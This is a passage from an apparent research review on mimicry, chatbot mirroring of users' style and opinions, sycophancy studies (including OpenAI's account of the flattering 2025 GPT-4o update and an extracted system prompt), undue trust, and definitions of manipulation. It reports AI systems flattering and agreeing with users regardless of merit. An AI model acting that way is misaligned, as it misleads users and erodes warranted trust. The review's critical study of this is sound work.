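0.89 × 0.4 − 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.30

so the published figure is too high by about a third. If 30.5% notice, roughly the proportion at Hale and Hamilton's one-second delay, the average falls to about 0.13, less than a third of the published figure. At about 44% it reaches zero, and beyond that copying does more harm than good. The same technique could therefore look successful in a journal and fail in a shop, even if the journal's figure is correct for the people it describes.

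The example depends on the detection rate, which is hard to measure. People may not admit to noticing, or may say they noticed only because the question suggested it. Wicher and colleagues point out that the answers depend on how researchers phrase the question and on what participants think they should say. Some researchers pay participants who correctly guess whether their partner was a confederate, which gives participants a reason to be candid but may seem unfair to those who guess wrong.

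The loss of 0.5 is even harder to estimate, because nobody assigns participants to notice the copying. Those who notice may be more suspicious in general, or may have disliked the character from the start and watched it more critically. Some may have moved more, which gave the program more to copy. The low trust ratings in the 2008 experiment could therefore be a result of noticing, a cause of it, or a sign of the kind of person who notices.

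Excluding people who notice the copying can also bias the comparison with the control group. Suppose suspicious people give everyone low ratings and are also the most likely to notice copying. Researchers will then remove many of them from the copied group but few or none from the control group, where there was no copying to notice. The copied group will give higher ratings on average even if copying has no effect. This problem affects experiments such as Bailenson and Yee's, which compared people who were copied with different people who were not. It is less serious in experiments such as Hale and Hamilton's, where each participant met both a copying and a non-copying character, because excluding a person removes both of their ratings.

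A few experiments keep everyone. Kot and Kulesza (2016), in *The Chameleon as a Leech*, excluded none of their 42 students. A confederate copied about four of a student's movements a minute, after a delay of one or two seconds, or sat still. The students she copied liked her more (5.54 vs. 4.81 out of 7, p = .022). This average includes anyone who noticed, which makes it closer to what a practitioner would want to know. But Kot and Kulesza don't report asking whether anyone did notice, the sample was small, and the control confederate was motionless, with the problems that brings. (Theirs is also the earlier experiment on self-esteem that Hipsz and colleagues followed up. The significant drop was in how much the copied students liked themselves, not in their self-esteem scores, where p = .098.)

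A better experiment would randomly assign people to copying that is easy or hard to notice, then analyze everyone in their assigned group. Hale and Hamilton varied the delay at random, but before comparing the ratings they excluded the people who noticed. Researchers could also tell a random half of the copied participants that they are being copied before they rate their partner, which would separate the effect of knowing from the traits of people who find out for themselves.

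Designers of computer characters have a good deal of control over how many people notice the copying. In The Psychologist's report on the 2005 experiment, the researchers predicted that such characters might become common in virtual reality, online chat rooms and video games, copying users "as subtly or as obviously as they are programmed to do". A company could measure how often users notice and reduce the copying until hardly any do.

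## Do chatbots mirror their users, and why?

Researchers programmed the virtual characters to copy people's head movements, but chatbots often match their users' writing even when nobody has asked them to. How much they match it depends on the model and on what researchers count as a match.

### Style in borrowed conversations

Blevins and colleagues had sixteen language models take over one speaker's side of existing dialogues. The models were four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Meta's Llama 3, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. The dialogues were everyday conversations written by English learners, American radio interviews and scenes from film scripts. Each model read at least five turns before writing its first reply, and the researchers cut replies off at 40 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), or about 30 words.

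Sixteen models and three sets of dialogues gave 48 combinations to test. In 44 of them, the model's function words matched the previous turn significantly better than a random line from another conversation did. The models matched the previous turn more closely than the original human speaker had on length in 30 combinations (62.5%), on reuse of the other speaker's words in 38 (79.2%) and on proper nouns in 17 (35.4%).

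Some of these comparisons are easy for a model to win. The characters in the film scripts hardly matched each other's function words, so a model could beat them with little matching of its own. A model can also match someone by leaving words out. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers ("some", "many") than the human speakers, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Only about a quarter of the human turns had a quantifier, so leaving them out usually looked like a match.

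Instruction-tuned models, which are closer than pretrained models to what people use, generally mirrored less, especially the Gemma ones. One reason is that they had their own patterns of wording. In one dialogue, a shop assistant points out the shelf with the medicine. The largest pretrained Gemma model answered "Thank you." The instruction-tuned version answered "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?", and it generally used conjunctions far more than people did. The exception was proper nouns, which instruction-tuned models repeated from the previous turn more often than people or pretrained models did.

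The evidence on grammar complicates this account. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalyzed the replies to the everyday conversations and counted how many grammatical constructions each reply shared with the previous turn. For example, a reply to "I gave you the book" shares its construction if it says "you sent your mother the letter" rather than "you sent the letter to your mother". All eight instruction-tuned models shared more constructions with the previous turn than the human speakers or their own pretrained versions did.

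However, their replies also shared more constructions with unrelated turns from other conversations. A reply with more grammatical structure will overlap more with almost anything. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the odds that an instruction-tuned model would reuse a given construction were about 40% lower than for a pretrained one. The two papers therefore agree that instruction tuning weakens adaptation to the other speaker, even though a reader comparing a message with its reply might see more resemblance.

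### Style in real conversations

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. Unlike the LSM score, her measure shows who is adapting to whom. It is the share of replies that contain a feature when the previous message contained it, minus the share of all replies that contain it. If a chatbot uses a negation in 50% of all its replies, but in 70% of its replies to messages that contain one, it scores 0.20.

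In English, the average adaptation score for function words was 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for its users, so ChatGPT adapted about twice as much. For common nouns, the scores were 0.442 and 0.141. ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all eight languages, and there was no consistent trend over the course of a conversation. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapted to each other in two sets of human conversations, where the function-word scores were 0.020 to 0.036.

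The noun result is less striking than it looks, because a question and its answer share a topic. Someone who asks how to freeze soup will get an answer with the word "soup" in it. Where she could, Blevins kept only nouns that have a synonym, but a word can have a synonym and still be the obvious one to use. The function-word result is better evidence of style mirroring, though it is small in absolute terms.

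These logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are not recent either. The newest model in the studies discussed here is GPT 5.1, from November 2025, and it was tested only for opinion mirroring. Developers change their models' tone from one release to the next, so none of these figures can be assumed to hold for a current chatbot without a new test.

### Opinions over two weeks

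Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether a chatbot agrees with users more as it learns more about them. This is the published version of their study on sycophancy and "perspective mimesis", now renamed agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, averaging 90 questions each on 10 different days. The researchers then asked several models new questions, with or without a student's conversation as context.

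To test agreement, they took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided the person asking was in the wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, judged each answer, counting it as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

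The table shows how often each model gave a sycophantic answer without context, and how many percentage points two kinds of context added to that rate. A memory profile is a summary of the user that a model extracts from the conversation, as commercial chatbots' memory features do.

| Model | Without context | Added by the user's conversations | Added by a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
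| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Not all of this is mirroring. The researchers also tried a context of conversations about facts and writing tasks that contained nothing about the student. This alone added 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini, two weeks of a student's own questions had no more effect than a similar amount of unrelated conversation.

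In a test of whether chatbots mirror users' viewpoints, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes. Students rated on a four-point scale how close two explanations were to their own views, one written with their conversation as context and one without it. Context made no significant difference on average (p = .44 for Claude and .78 for GPT), but it did when the model could work out the student's politics. Among students who said the model had described their views very accurately, explanations written with context scored about a quarter to half a point higher than among those whose views the model had declined to guess.

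We would expect this if models tilt their explanations toward users whose politics they can infer. But the same students rated both how well the model understood them and how close its explanations were to their views, and students who felt understood may have rated both generously. Those whose politics were easy to guess had presumably revealed more about their political views, so they may differ from the others in other ways.

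### What users see

People who talk to chatbots about their feelings are likely to see the most mirroring, because they write informally and at length. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, most of them young and living in Britain. The participants kept diaries for two weeks and gave interviews, and 22 also shared a total of 75 chat transcripts.

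In the transcripts of 10 participants, the chatbot adopted styles, words or names that the person liked, such as "mate" or "brother". One participant put "lol thank you" in parentheses before asking a question, and the chatbot's reply also opened with a parenthesis and "LOL". Another asked the chatbot to be more conversational and then to write less, and it went from a chatty paragraph to "Got it. Short and sweet. What's up?" In the second case, the chatbot was following instructions more than mirroring. The study counts both cases as personalized language, so not all 10 transcripts show unprompted copying.

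The chatbots did not match their users' message length. Their messages averaged 266 words and the users' averaged 38, a gap that some participants found tiresome. The gap also casts doubt on how far the length-matching result from the borrowed conversations applies to real use, because replies in those conversations were limited to 40 tokens.

Participants sometimes noticed the copying. One said that when ChatGPT tried to be casual, it felt "like your dad trying to use Gen Z slang". Half of the participants worried that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, and the researchers found strongly agreeable replies in six participants' transcripts. Participants chose which transcripts to share, and one researcher did most of the coding, so the study illustrates mirroring but cannot establish how common it is.

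### Why chatbots mirror

The simplest cause is that language models tend to continue a text in the style it began in. Blevins and colleagues suggest that models learn this in pretraining, because many of the documents have a single author who writes in much the same style throughout. This hypothesis fits the stronger mirroring of pretrained models, but they did not test it directly.

The same mechanism should also make a chatbot consistent with itself. On most measures, the models' first replies in the borrowed conversations were more like the earlier lines of the speaker they replaced than the lines of the person they were answering. Human speakers showed the same pattern. A chatbot that opens formally may therefore tend to stay formal while also tending to pick up the user's slang, though nobody has shown this for ordinary chats, where the model has no earlier speaker to imitate.

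The next stage, training on human ratings, seems to affect style and opinions differently. It tends to give chatbots a recognizable style of their own, which would explain why instruction-tuned models match their users' function words less. But it makes them more likely to agree with users if raters prefer agreement.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger. The company finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025. OpenAI uses several scores to rate a model's answers during training, and the update, among other changes, added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that such clicks can favor agreeable answers. Some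 of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI researchers were also working on mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the company's pre-launch checks.

A third cause is the company's instructions to the model, some of which became public in the same episode. Willison (2025) compared two GPT-4o system prompts that a user had extracted from the chatbot, one from before the first fix and one from after. The earlier prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement included instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had not published either prompt, but its account confirms that it changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began returning users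 to the previous model the next day.

According to OpenAI, the sentence about matching the user's vibe did not cause the problem. Willison, who had at first blamed that sentence, later reported this and added that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company withdrew the update. So ChatGPT had instructions to mirror its users' tone, apparently for some time, without becoming as sycophantic as it did that April. An instruction about tone probably increases style mirroring, but we can't tell from this episode by how much, because the model and the prompt changed within days of each other.

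In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to use both training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. That is a commercial reason to let a chatbot adapt to each user, and rewording the prompts will not remove it.

Memory gives a chatbot more to adapt to. In the study by Jain and colleagues, memory profiles had a large effect on three of the five models, but the researchers also instructed the models to personalize their answers. They suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user, which would explain why a short profile affected Gemini and Claude much more than the full conversation did. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases in its own product, but that it has no evidence of a general increase.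 Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's claim because they cannot see how commercial chatbots build and use their memories.

### How this differs from human mimicry

Unlike a human mimicker, a text chatbot has no body to copy with. It can also mirror a user's words at any length without strain, whereas confederates found copying mentally demanding.

The motives differ too. People copy others more when they want to get along with them. Blevins and colleagues stress that a model can match its user as closely as a person would without that wish, and these studies don't show that models have it.

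People also adjust their wording to what they believe about the listener. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which speakers reused the words of a child or a non-native speaker more than those of a native adult, apparently to make themselves understood. In one study of spoken conversation, people reused a partner's sentence structures less when they believed the partner was artificial. Little is known about whether chatbots vary their mirroring in a similar way. Jain and colleagues found no significant link between agreement and the student's gender or politics, but with 38 students they could have missed a modest one.

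People and chatbots also differ in recall. A person usually remembers the gist of what someone said ten minutes ago but forgets the wording, while a chatbot receives the user's exact words again with every new message, up to the limit of text it can process. The students' conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 words, and the models could draw on any sentence in them, though they do not use all of the text equally well. In the borrowed conversations, the models repeated names from the most recent turn much more often than names from earlier turns. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers had to exclude those from its results.

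## Does a mirroring chatbot gain undue trust or influence?

Mirroring may help a chatbot without creating undue trust. Users might enjoy the conversation more and come back more often, yet still check the answers as carefully as before. To detect undue trust, researchers have to measure the chatbot's accuracy as well as its users' trust.

### How to test for undue trust

The cleanest experiment would compare two versions of a chatbot that give the same answers, including some the researchers know are wrong, and differ only in how closely they match each user's style. Participants would then use the answers in a task, such as revising an estimate or choosing a product, so that the experiment could measure reliance, meaning whether people act on what the chatbot tells them, as well as ratings of trust.

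In an invented example, a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and its users accept 75% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, they accept 52.5 correct ones (75% of 70) and 22.5 wrong ones (75% of 30). If mirroring raises the acceptance rate to 85% without changing the chatbot's accuracy, they accept 59.5 correct answers and 25.5 wrong ones, an increase of 7 correct answers and 3 errors.

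The extra trust is undue, because a matching style is no evidence that an answer is right. But it isn't necessarily bad for users, who were rejecting many good answers before. They end up worse off only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times (7 / 3) as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. That is plausible for medicine doses but unlikely for film recommendations.

The users in this example cannot tell good answers from bad ones. More discerning users might also accept 75 answers out of 100, but those would include 63 of the 70 correct answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. If mirroring made these discerning users less critical, they might accept 65 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

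| Invented users | Correct answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | All answers accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscerning, without mirroring | 52.5 | 22.5 | 75 |
| Undiscerning, with mirroring | 59.5 | 25.5 | 85 |
| Discerning, without mirroring | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Discerning, with mirroring | 65 | 20 | 85 |

In both cases acceptance rises from 75% to 85%, but the discerning users accept 8 more wrong answers and only 2 more correct ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record which answers people accepted, not only how often they accepted one.

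Trust ratings are even less informative. A rating may rise because the user liked the conversation, and even a real rise in trust may only correct earlier excessive suspicion. Ratings also don't measure what people lose by trusting, and in the American text-chat negotiation the more trusting group of candidates earned fewer points.

This test works for style mirroring, where the answers can stay the same. It doesn't work for opinion mirroring, because a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user gives a worse answer. A better test there is whether users trust the chatbot less as its answers get worse. If their trust stays the same, it is undue even though it hasn't risen.

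### A chatbot that adapts its style

For style, *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) comes fairly close to this design, though Brandt and Wang measured ratings, not reliance. After exclusions, the sample was 162 American adults, who each chatted for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Brandt and Wang predicted in their preregistration that people would prefer a version that adapted to their style.

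One version had the same style instruction throughout, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other, before every reply, a program analyzed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into a style instruction. If the user wrote informally, the program might tell the model to be casual, friendly and social. Participants did not know which version they had.

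Participants preferred the version that didn't adapt. On five-point scales, they found it more satisfying (p = .009), more humanlike (p = .022) and more personalized (p = .046). Trust was also higher for the static version, but the difference just missed significance (p = .056). Rapport, engagement and sense of social presence did not differ significantly. Participants even rated the static chatbot as better at adapting to the way they talked than the one that did adapt (4.14 against 3.74, p = .003).

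Brandt and Wang compared the styles on seven main ratings, and none of the differences would be significant after a standard correction for seven tests. So the experiment is only modest evidence that adapting harms a chatbot. It is better evidence against the prediction that adapting helps, because there was no sign that it did.

Their explanation is that the adapting chatbot changed its manner from one reply to the next and so seemed to have no settled character. People expect a conversation partner to behave consistently, and a partner who turns breezy after one joke and formal after one serious question may seem odd. This is plausible but untested, because they did not vary how quickly or how often the style changed. The adapting chatbot may instead have followed its instructions clumsily, since telling a chatbot to be casual can easily produce forced cheerfulness.

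The biggest weakness is that the two chatbots' average language style matching (LSM), which Brandt and Wang calculated for each turn, did not differ significantly. The static chatbot's score did fall by about 0.006 a turn relative to the adapting one's, which held steadier. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot that keeps changing its tone with one that doesn't, more than it compares a lot of mirroring with a little. It also has no condition without mirroring, because language models tend to match their users' function words without being told to.

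If the two averages were about the same and the static chatbot's score was falling, it probably matched its users better at the start. That might have mattered, because people form impressions early, and in the text negotiations copying helped when it came early. Brandt and Wang don't propose this explanation, and their data can't show whether it's right.

Brandt and Wang also varied the chatbot's picture. Some participants saw none, some chose an animal from a gallery, and some described a character for an image generator to draw. Those who designed their own character reported more rapport than those who chose from the gallery (3.96 against 3.53, adjusted p = .013). Brandt and Wang conclude that visible control builds a bond better than hidden copying. However, neither group differed significantly from the people who had no picture, so the evidence that designing a character helps is fairly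 weak.

The experiment could not have detected undue trust even if participants had trusted the adapting chatbot more. The recruitment notice told them that the chat would cover everyday topics and had no right or wrong answers, so trusting the chatbot could not lead them to a wrong answer. The trust scale combined questions about the chatbot's honesty, its ability and whether it had the user's interests at heart.

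Brandt and Wang cite earlier studies that were more favorable to adapting. In some, people found a chatbot more trustworthy when its language aligned with theirs, especially if they talked in a considerate, less involved way. In another, alignment made a task feel like less work. Smoother adaptation might do better than Brandt and Wang's version did, and they suggest limiting the size of each change or spreading it over several turns.

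### A chatbot that adapts its opinions

Opinion mirroring had a more complicated effect in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), in which 224 American adults discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Sun and Wang chose the subject because opinion on it was about evenly divided in a preliminary survey, with 45% positive and 40% negative.

Every chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Half of the chatbots then adapted to that opinion, giving supporters of self-driving cars only the benefits and skeptics only the risks. The other half presented both sides to everyone. Sun and Wang also varied the tone by having some chatbots praise the participant ("That's an excellent point!") and others remain neutral and professional. All four versions drew on the same collection of facts.

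The adapting chatbots annoyed people less, with reactance averaging 2.09, compared with 2.75 for a balanced chatbot (p = .004). Participants who felt less reactance also rated the chatbot as more competent and were more willing to use it again. The paper claims the same link for emotional trust, but the interval it reports for that link includes zero.

Whether the adapting seemed sincere depended on the tone. The table gives average authenticity ratings out of 7 and the share of participants whose view of self-driving cars stayed the same or became stronger.

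| Chatbot | Authenticity | View unchanged or stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, adapted to the user's opinion | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral, gave both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |
| Complimentary, adapted to the user's opinion | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary, gave both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |

Neutral chatbots seemed more authentic when they took the user's side, while complimentary ones seemed less authentic when they did. This interaction between tone and opinion is significant (p = .033), but a rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that neither difference would be significant alone (p ≈ .19 for the neutral chatbots and p ≈ .09 for the complimentary ones).

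Sun and Wang report an indirect effect on trust, in which adapting changes how authentic people find the chatbot, and people who find it more authentic also trust it more. They overstate this in their abstract, where they write that adapting raised trust in the neutral chatbot and lowered it in the complimentary one. Some of the intervals only just exclude zero (for trust in the chatbot's competence, −.37 to −.01). It could also be that trusting the chatbot made people see it as authentic, rather than the reverse.

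The manipulation of tone was also weak. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81 out of 7). They also did not see a large difference between the adapting and balanced chatbots in how much they seemed to adjust their opinions (4.58 against 4.01), although the adapting chatbots withheld half of the evidence.

Even a small gain in trust would be a concern here, because an adapting chatbot gave a less complete picture than a balanced one. Users had a reason to trust it less, but users of the neutral version apparently did not trust it less. One of them wrote that the chatbot seemed to agree with him because "I was making good points" about driverless cars. He took the agreement as evidence for his opinion, but the researchers had told the chatbot to agree.

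Twenty-six participants who used the complimentary version made skeptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". The praise seems to have made them suspicious. If so, the flattery people complain about most may be less of a threat than matter-of-fact agreement, which gives them no reason for suspicion. The comments illustrate this possibility, but the researchers caution that they don't show systematic differences between the versions.

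Sun and Wang asked participants for their opinion of self-driving cars before and after the chat and found no significant overall change (p = .397). But an average is a poor test of opinion mirroring, because the changes cancel out if supporters become keener and skeptics more doubtful. The percentages in the table avoid this problem, and they are higher for both adapting chatbots. However, they come from an exploratory analysis without a significance test, and they count people whose opinions did not change as reinforced. The average change was a little smaller with the adapting chatbots (0.34 and 0.40) than with the balanced ones (0.45 for both). If the adapting chatbots had any influence, it may have been to leave unchanged the opinions of a few people who would have shifted after a balanced conversation.

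### A chatbot with the user's personality

A chatbot can also resemble its user without copying anything in the conversation. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, gave chatbots personalities that matched or did not match the participants'. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and in each of three experiments they talked to two versions of it. They then rated how similar they felt to each version, how much they had enjoyed the chat, and whether they felt understood. The researchers averaged six such ratings into an affiliation score from −2 to 2.

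In one experiment, with 89 participants in the analysis, GPT-4 played either an anxious person or a calm one. Most people preferred the calm one (an average of 0.61, against −0.20). But the more anxious participants were, the more they liked the anxious chatbot (ρ = .30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their anxiety was not significantly related to how they felt about the calm one. Another experiment showed the same pattern for outgoing participants and an outgoing chatbot, but introverts did not respond to an introverted chatbot in the same way, perhaps because quietness is hard to convey in a chat.

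In the final, preregistered experiment, 100 participants filled in a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. GPT-4.1 then played one character with each participant's exact scores and another with the opposite scores. Participants felt closer to the character that mirrored them, by 0.57 standard deviations (p < .001), and 64% preferred it.

This is the clearest positive result for any kind of mirroring by chatbots, but its comparison has a familiar problem. The control chatbot was the participant's opposite, much like the confederates who leaned back whenever a customer leaned forward, and the study included no ordinary chatbot. The result could mean that people like a chatbot that resembles them, or that they dislike one that is their opposite.

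Another, simpler explanation is that most people like a friendly chatbot. For friendly, outgoing people, the mirroring chatbot is friendly and outgoing and the opposite one is cold and withdrawn, so they prefer the mirror. For disagreeable people, the opposite chatbot is the friendly one, and some of them may prefer it. This explanation fits two findings. The mirroring chatbot wrote more positive messages than the other one, by a standard deviation, and agreeable and extroverted participants preferred it more strongly. The experiment on anxiety is harder to explain this way, since an anxious chatbot is not more pleasant to talk to. But even there, the reported results show only that anxious people minded the anxious chatbot less than others did, not that they preferred it to the calm one.

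In two of the six ratings, participants judged whether the chatbot seemed similar to them or different. If the researchers gave a chatbot a participant's personality and the participant noticed the resemblance, the affiliation score would go up even if the participant did not like the chatbot any better.

Participants did not rate trust and were given no advice to follow. In a short account of the work, *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, the team nevertheless speculates that matching a chatbot's displayed psychology to the user's could increase the user's sense of care, empathy and trust, perhaps in healthcare. The account acknowledges a fellowship from OneReach.ai, which provided the study's conversational AI platform, and the paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations.

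The chatbots in these experiments mirrored participants' questionnaire answers, not their writing style. In the first two experiments, the researchers limited how much of the conversation GPT-4 could see, partly to stop it from drifting toward the participant's own language. Commercial chatbots have no such limit, and over a long conversation they might mirror both what a questionnaire would measure and how the user writes.

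### When ratings and behavior come apart

Research on chatbots with fixed styles, which don't adapt to the user, helps show how well trust ratings indicate behavior. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people from the EU and the UK spent three minutes with one of eight chatbots that asked them to support a wildlife charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give.

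Donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbots (p = .07). People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less (p = .02) and thought them less competent (p < .001). They still gave them more money, but the difference was very small and only marginally significant (p = .05).

Across the whole sample, however, participants who trusted the chatbot more also donated more. Each additional point of trust went with an extra €0.97, and each point of perceived competence with an extra €0.92. Yet the more trusted chatbots did not raise more money. Generous people may both give higher ratings and donate more, in which case making a chatbot seem more trustworthy would not raise donations.

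The charity was fictional, and the researchers had told every chatbot to invent realistic data and stories, so any confidence in these figures was misplaced, whatever the chatbot's personality. Because all eight chatbots did this, we cannot tell from the experiment which style made people more likely to believe false information. The money was also virtual, so participants may have given up very little by donating it.

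*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer measure of behavior. It asked people to find an embassy on a map of an unfamiliar city. The route was the same for everyone, but some had help from a friendly chatbot, some from a blunt one, and some had only written step-by-step instructions. Users of the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the communication than users of the blunt one, and more of them found the embassy, but the people with no chatbot did best.

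This is a good illustration of why satisfaction should not count as help. The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when people seemed confused, which would help anyone find an embassy, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The directions were correct, so following them was always the right thing to do. To detect undue trust, the researchers would have to send some people the wrong way and see whether they followed the friendly chatbot for longer.

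*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a chatbot's warmth adds to trust. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth and, separately, low, medium or high competence. The 58 people in this part of the study, most of them probably students, talked to every combination and rated each one on seven-point scales. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while going from low to high warmth raised it by 0.6, with nearly all of that gain between low and medium.

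The effect of warmth did not depend significantly on competence (p = .90), so a warm manner seems to have increased trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one. This is the closest of these results to undue trust, but it is based on ratings, and the instructions about warmth could have changed the content of the answers as well as their tone.

The much larger effect of competence is only partly reassuring. The researchers had told the least competent chatbot to be bad, so participants could presumably see that it was. A real chatbot usually makes its mistakes in the same fluent prose as its correct answers. Users who can't tell the difference can't respond to it, so warmth might count for more with them.

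Warmth also made people feel about one point more similar to the chatbot, although it had not copied them. In studies of mirroring, a high similarity rating therefore doesn't show that users noticed any resemblance, because the chatbot's friendliness may have raised the rating.

### Rapport or information?

Genç and colleagues cite research in which chatbots shifted people's beliefs about polarized political issues. But a chatbot can persuade people without building rapport or mirroring them. It can quickly produce many relevant facts and respond to the particular objection someone has just raised. Responding to objections is a form of personalization, but it works by choosing a better argument for the person, which a chatbot can do in a style nothing like theirs.

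The best way to separate these causes is to keep the arguments the same and change how people receive them. In one study that Genç and colleagues describe, the same arguments for the COVID-19 vaccine were more convincing from a chatbot than on a web page, so information wasn't the whole explanation. Rapport could explain the rest, but people may also read a message more carefully in a conversation than on a long page. In another study, chatbots raised more money for charity when people perceived them as human. That seems more like an effect of rapport, though a chatbot that seems human may also argue well.

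The experiments on style suggest that rapport plays a fairly small role. The eight personalities in the charity experiment made no significant difference to donations. Friendliness mattered much less for trust than competence did. Neither the chatbots that took the user's side on self-driving cars nor the balanced ones changed opinions significantly overall, so there was little persuasion to explain in that case. None of these studies varied the amount of information while holding style constant and then measured persuasion, which would be needed to compare the effects of information and style.

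None of them both varied style mirroring and measured a decision, either. Brandt and Wang varied the style and asked for ratings. Genç and colleagues measured donations but did not have the chatbots adapt to anyone. Their results leave open whether a chatbot that writes like its user can change the user's opinion, sell more to them or get them to take bad advice.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of mimicry. Results for virtual characters were mixed after Bailenson and Yee's early success, but the large field experiment on donations suggests that copying people's words can affect their decisions, though probably slightly.

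A small effect would be hard to detect in experiments the size of those run so far. Brandt and Wang had about 81 people for each style, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would have needed nearly 400 for each. A company with millions of users can run a test of that size in an afternoon, and even a much smaller difference might be useful to it.

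## Is it manipulation for a chatbot to mirror its user?

Suppose a company runs such a test, finds that customers buy slightly more from a chatbot that writes the way they do, and keeps the mirroring for that reason. Many people would call this manipulation. Yet a shop assistant who chats informally with an informal customer may also sell more by sounding like the customer, and few people would object. Whether the two cases differ depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers mostly agree that it falls between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about how to define it.

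### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. People who find out afterwards that they were manipulated feel "played", because they realize they didn't understand why they acted as they did.

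The usual objection to this definition is that some manipulation is obvious. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), mentions nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people can hardly fail to notice. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* repeats an example in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing and still cancel the trip. Klenk also points out that, under the definition, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's vanity has not manipulated anyone if the buyer sees through it. Yet he did exactly what he would have done with a less alert buyer. Susser and colleagues accept this consequence and say he tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

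Another common definition, that manipulation bypasses the other person's reason, is either too narrow or too broad. If it requires that the person not think at all, as people imagine happens with subliminal advertising, it excludes nearly every real case, since the daughter does think before she cancels her trip. Extending it to any influence that isn't rational includes too much. Graphic warnings about smoking often give smokers no new information, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview shows the employer very little about how he looks or works on other days, but few people would call either manipulation.

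In 1996, Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account and explains that the standard is the influencer's own. Iago manipulates Othello because he knows that the jealousy he is stirring up has no basis. On this account, someone who passes on a false rumor they sincerely believe does not manipulate anyone. Other philosophers ask instead whether the resulting belief or emotion really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks.

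Nagging, peer pressure and charm are a problem for both versions because they don't seem to give people mistaken beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Noggle has since broadened the account to include inducing mistakes of any kind, such as giving in against one's better judgment. This covers the parent who buys a child a phone to stop the nagging, though critics doubt that pressure always works through weakness of will.

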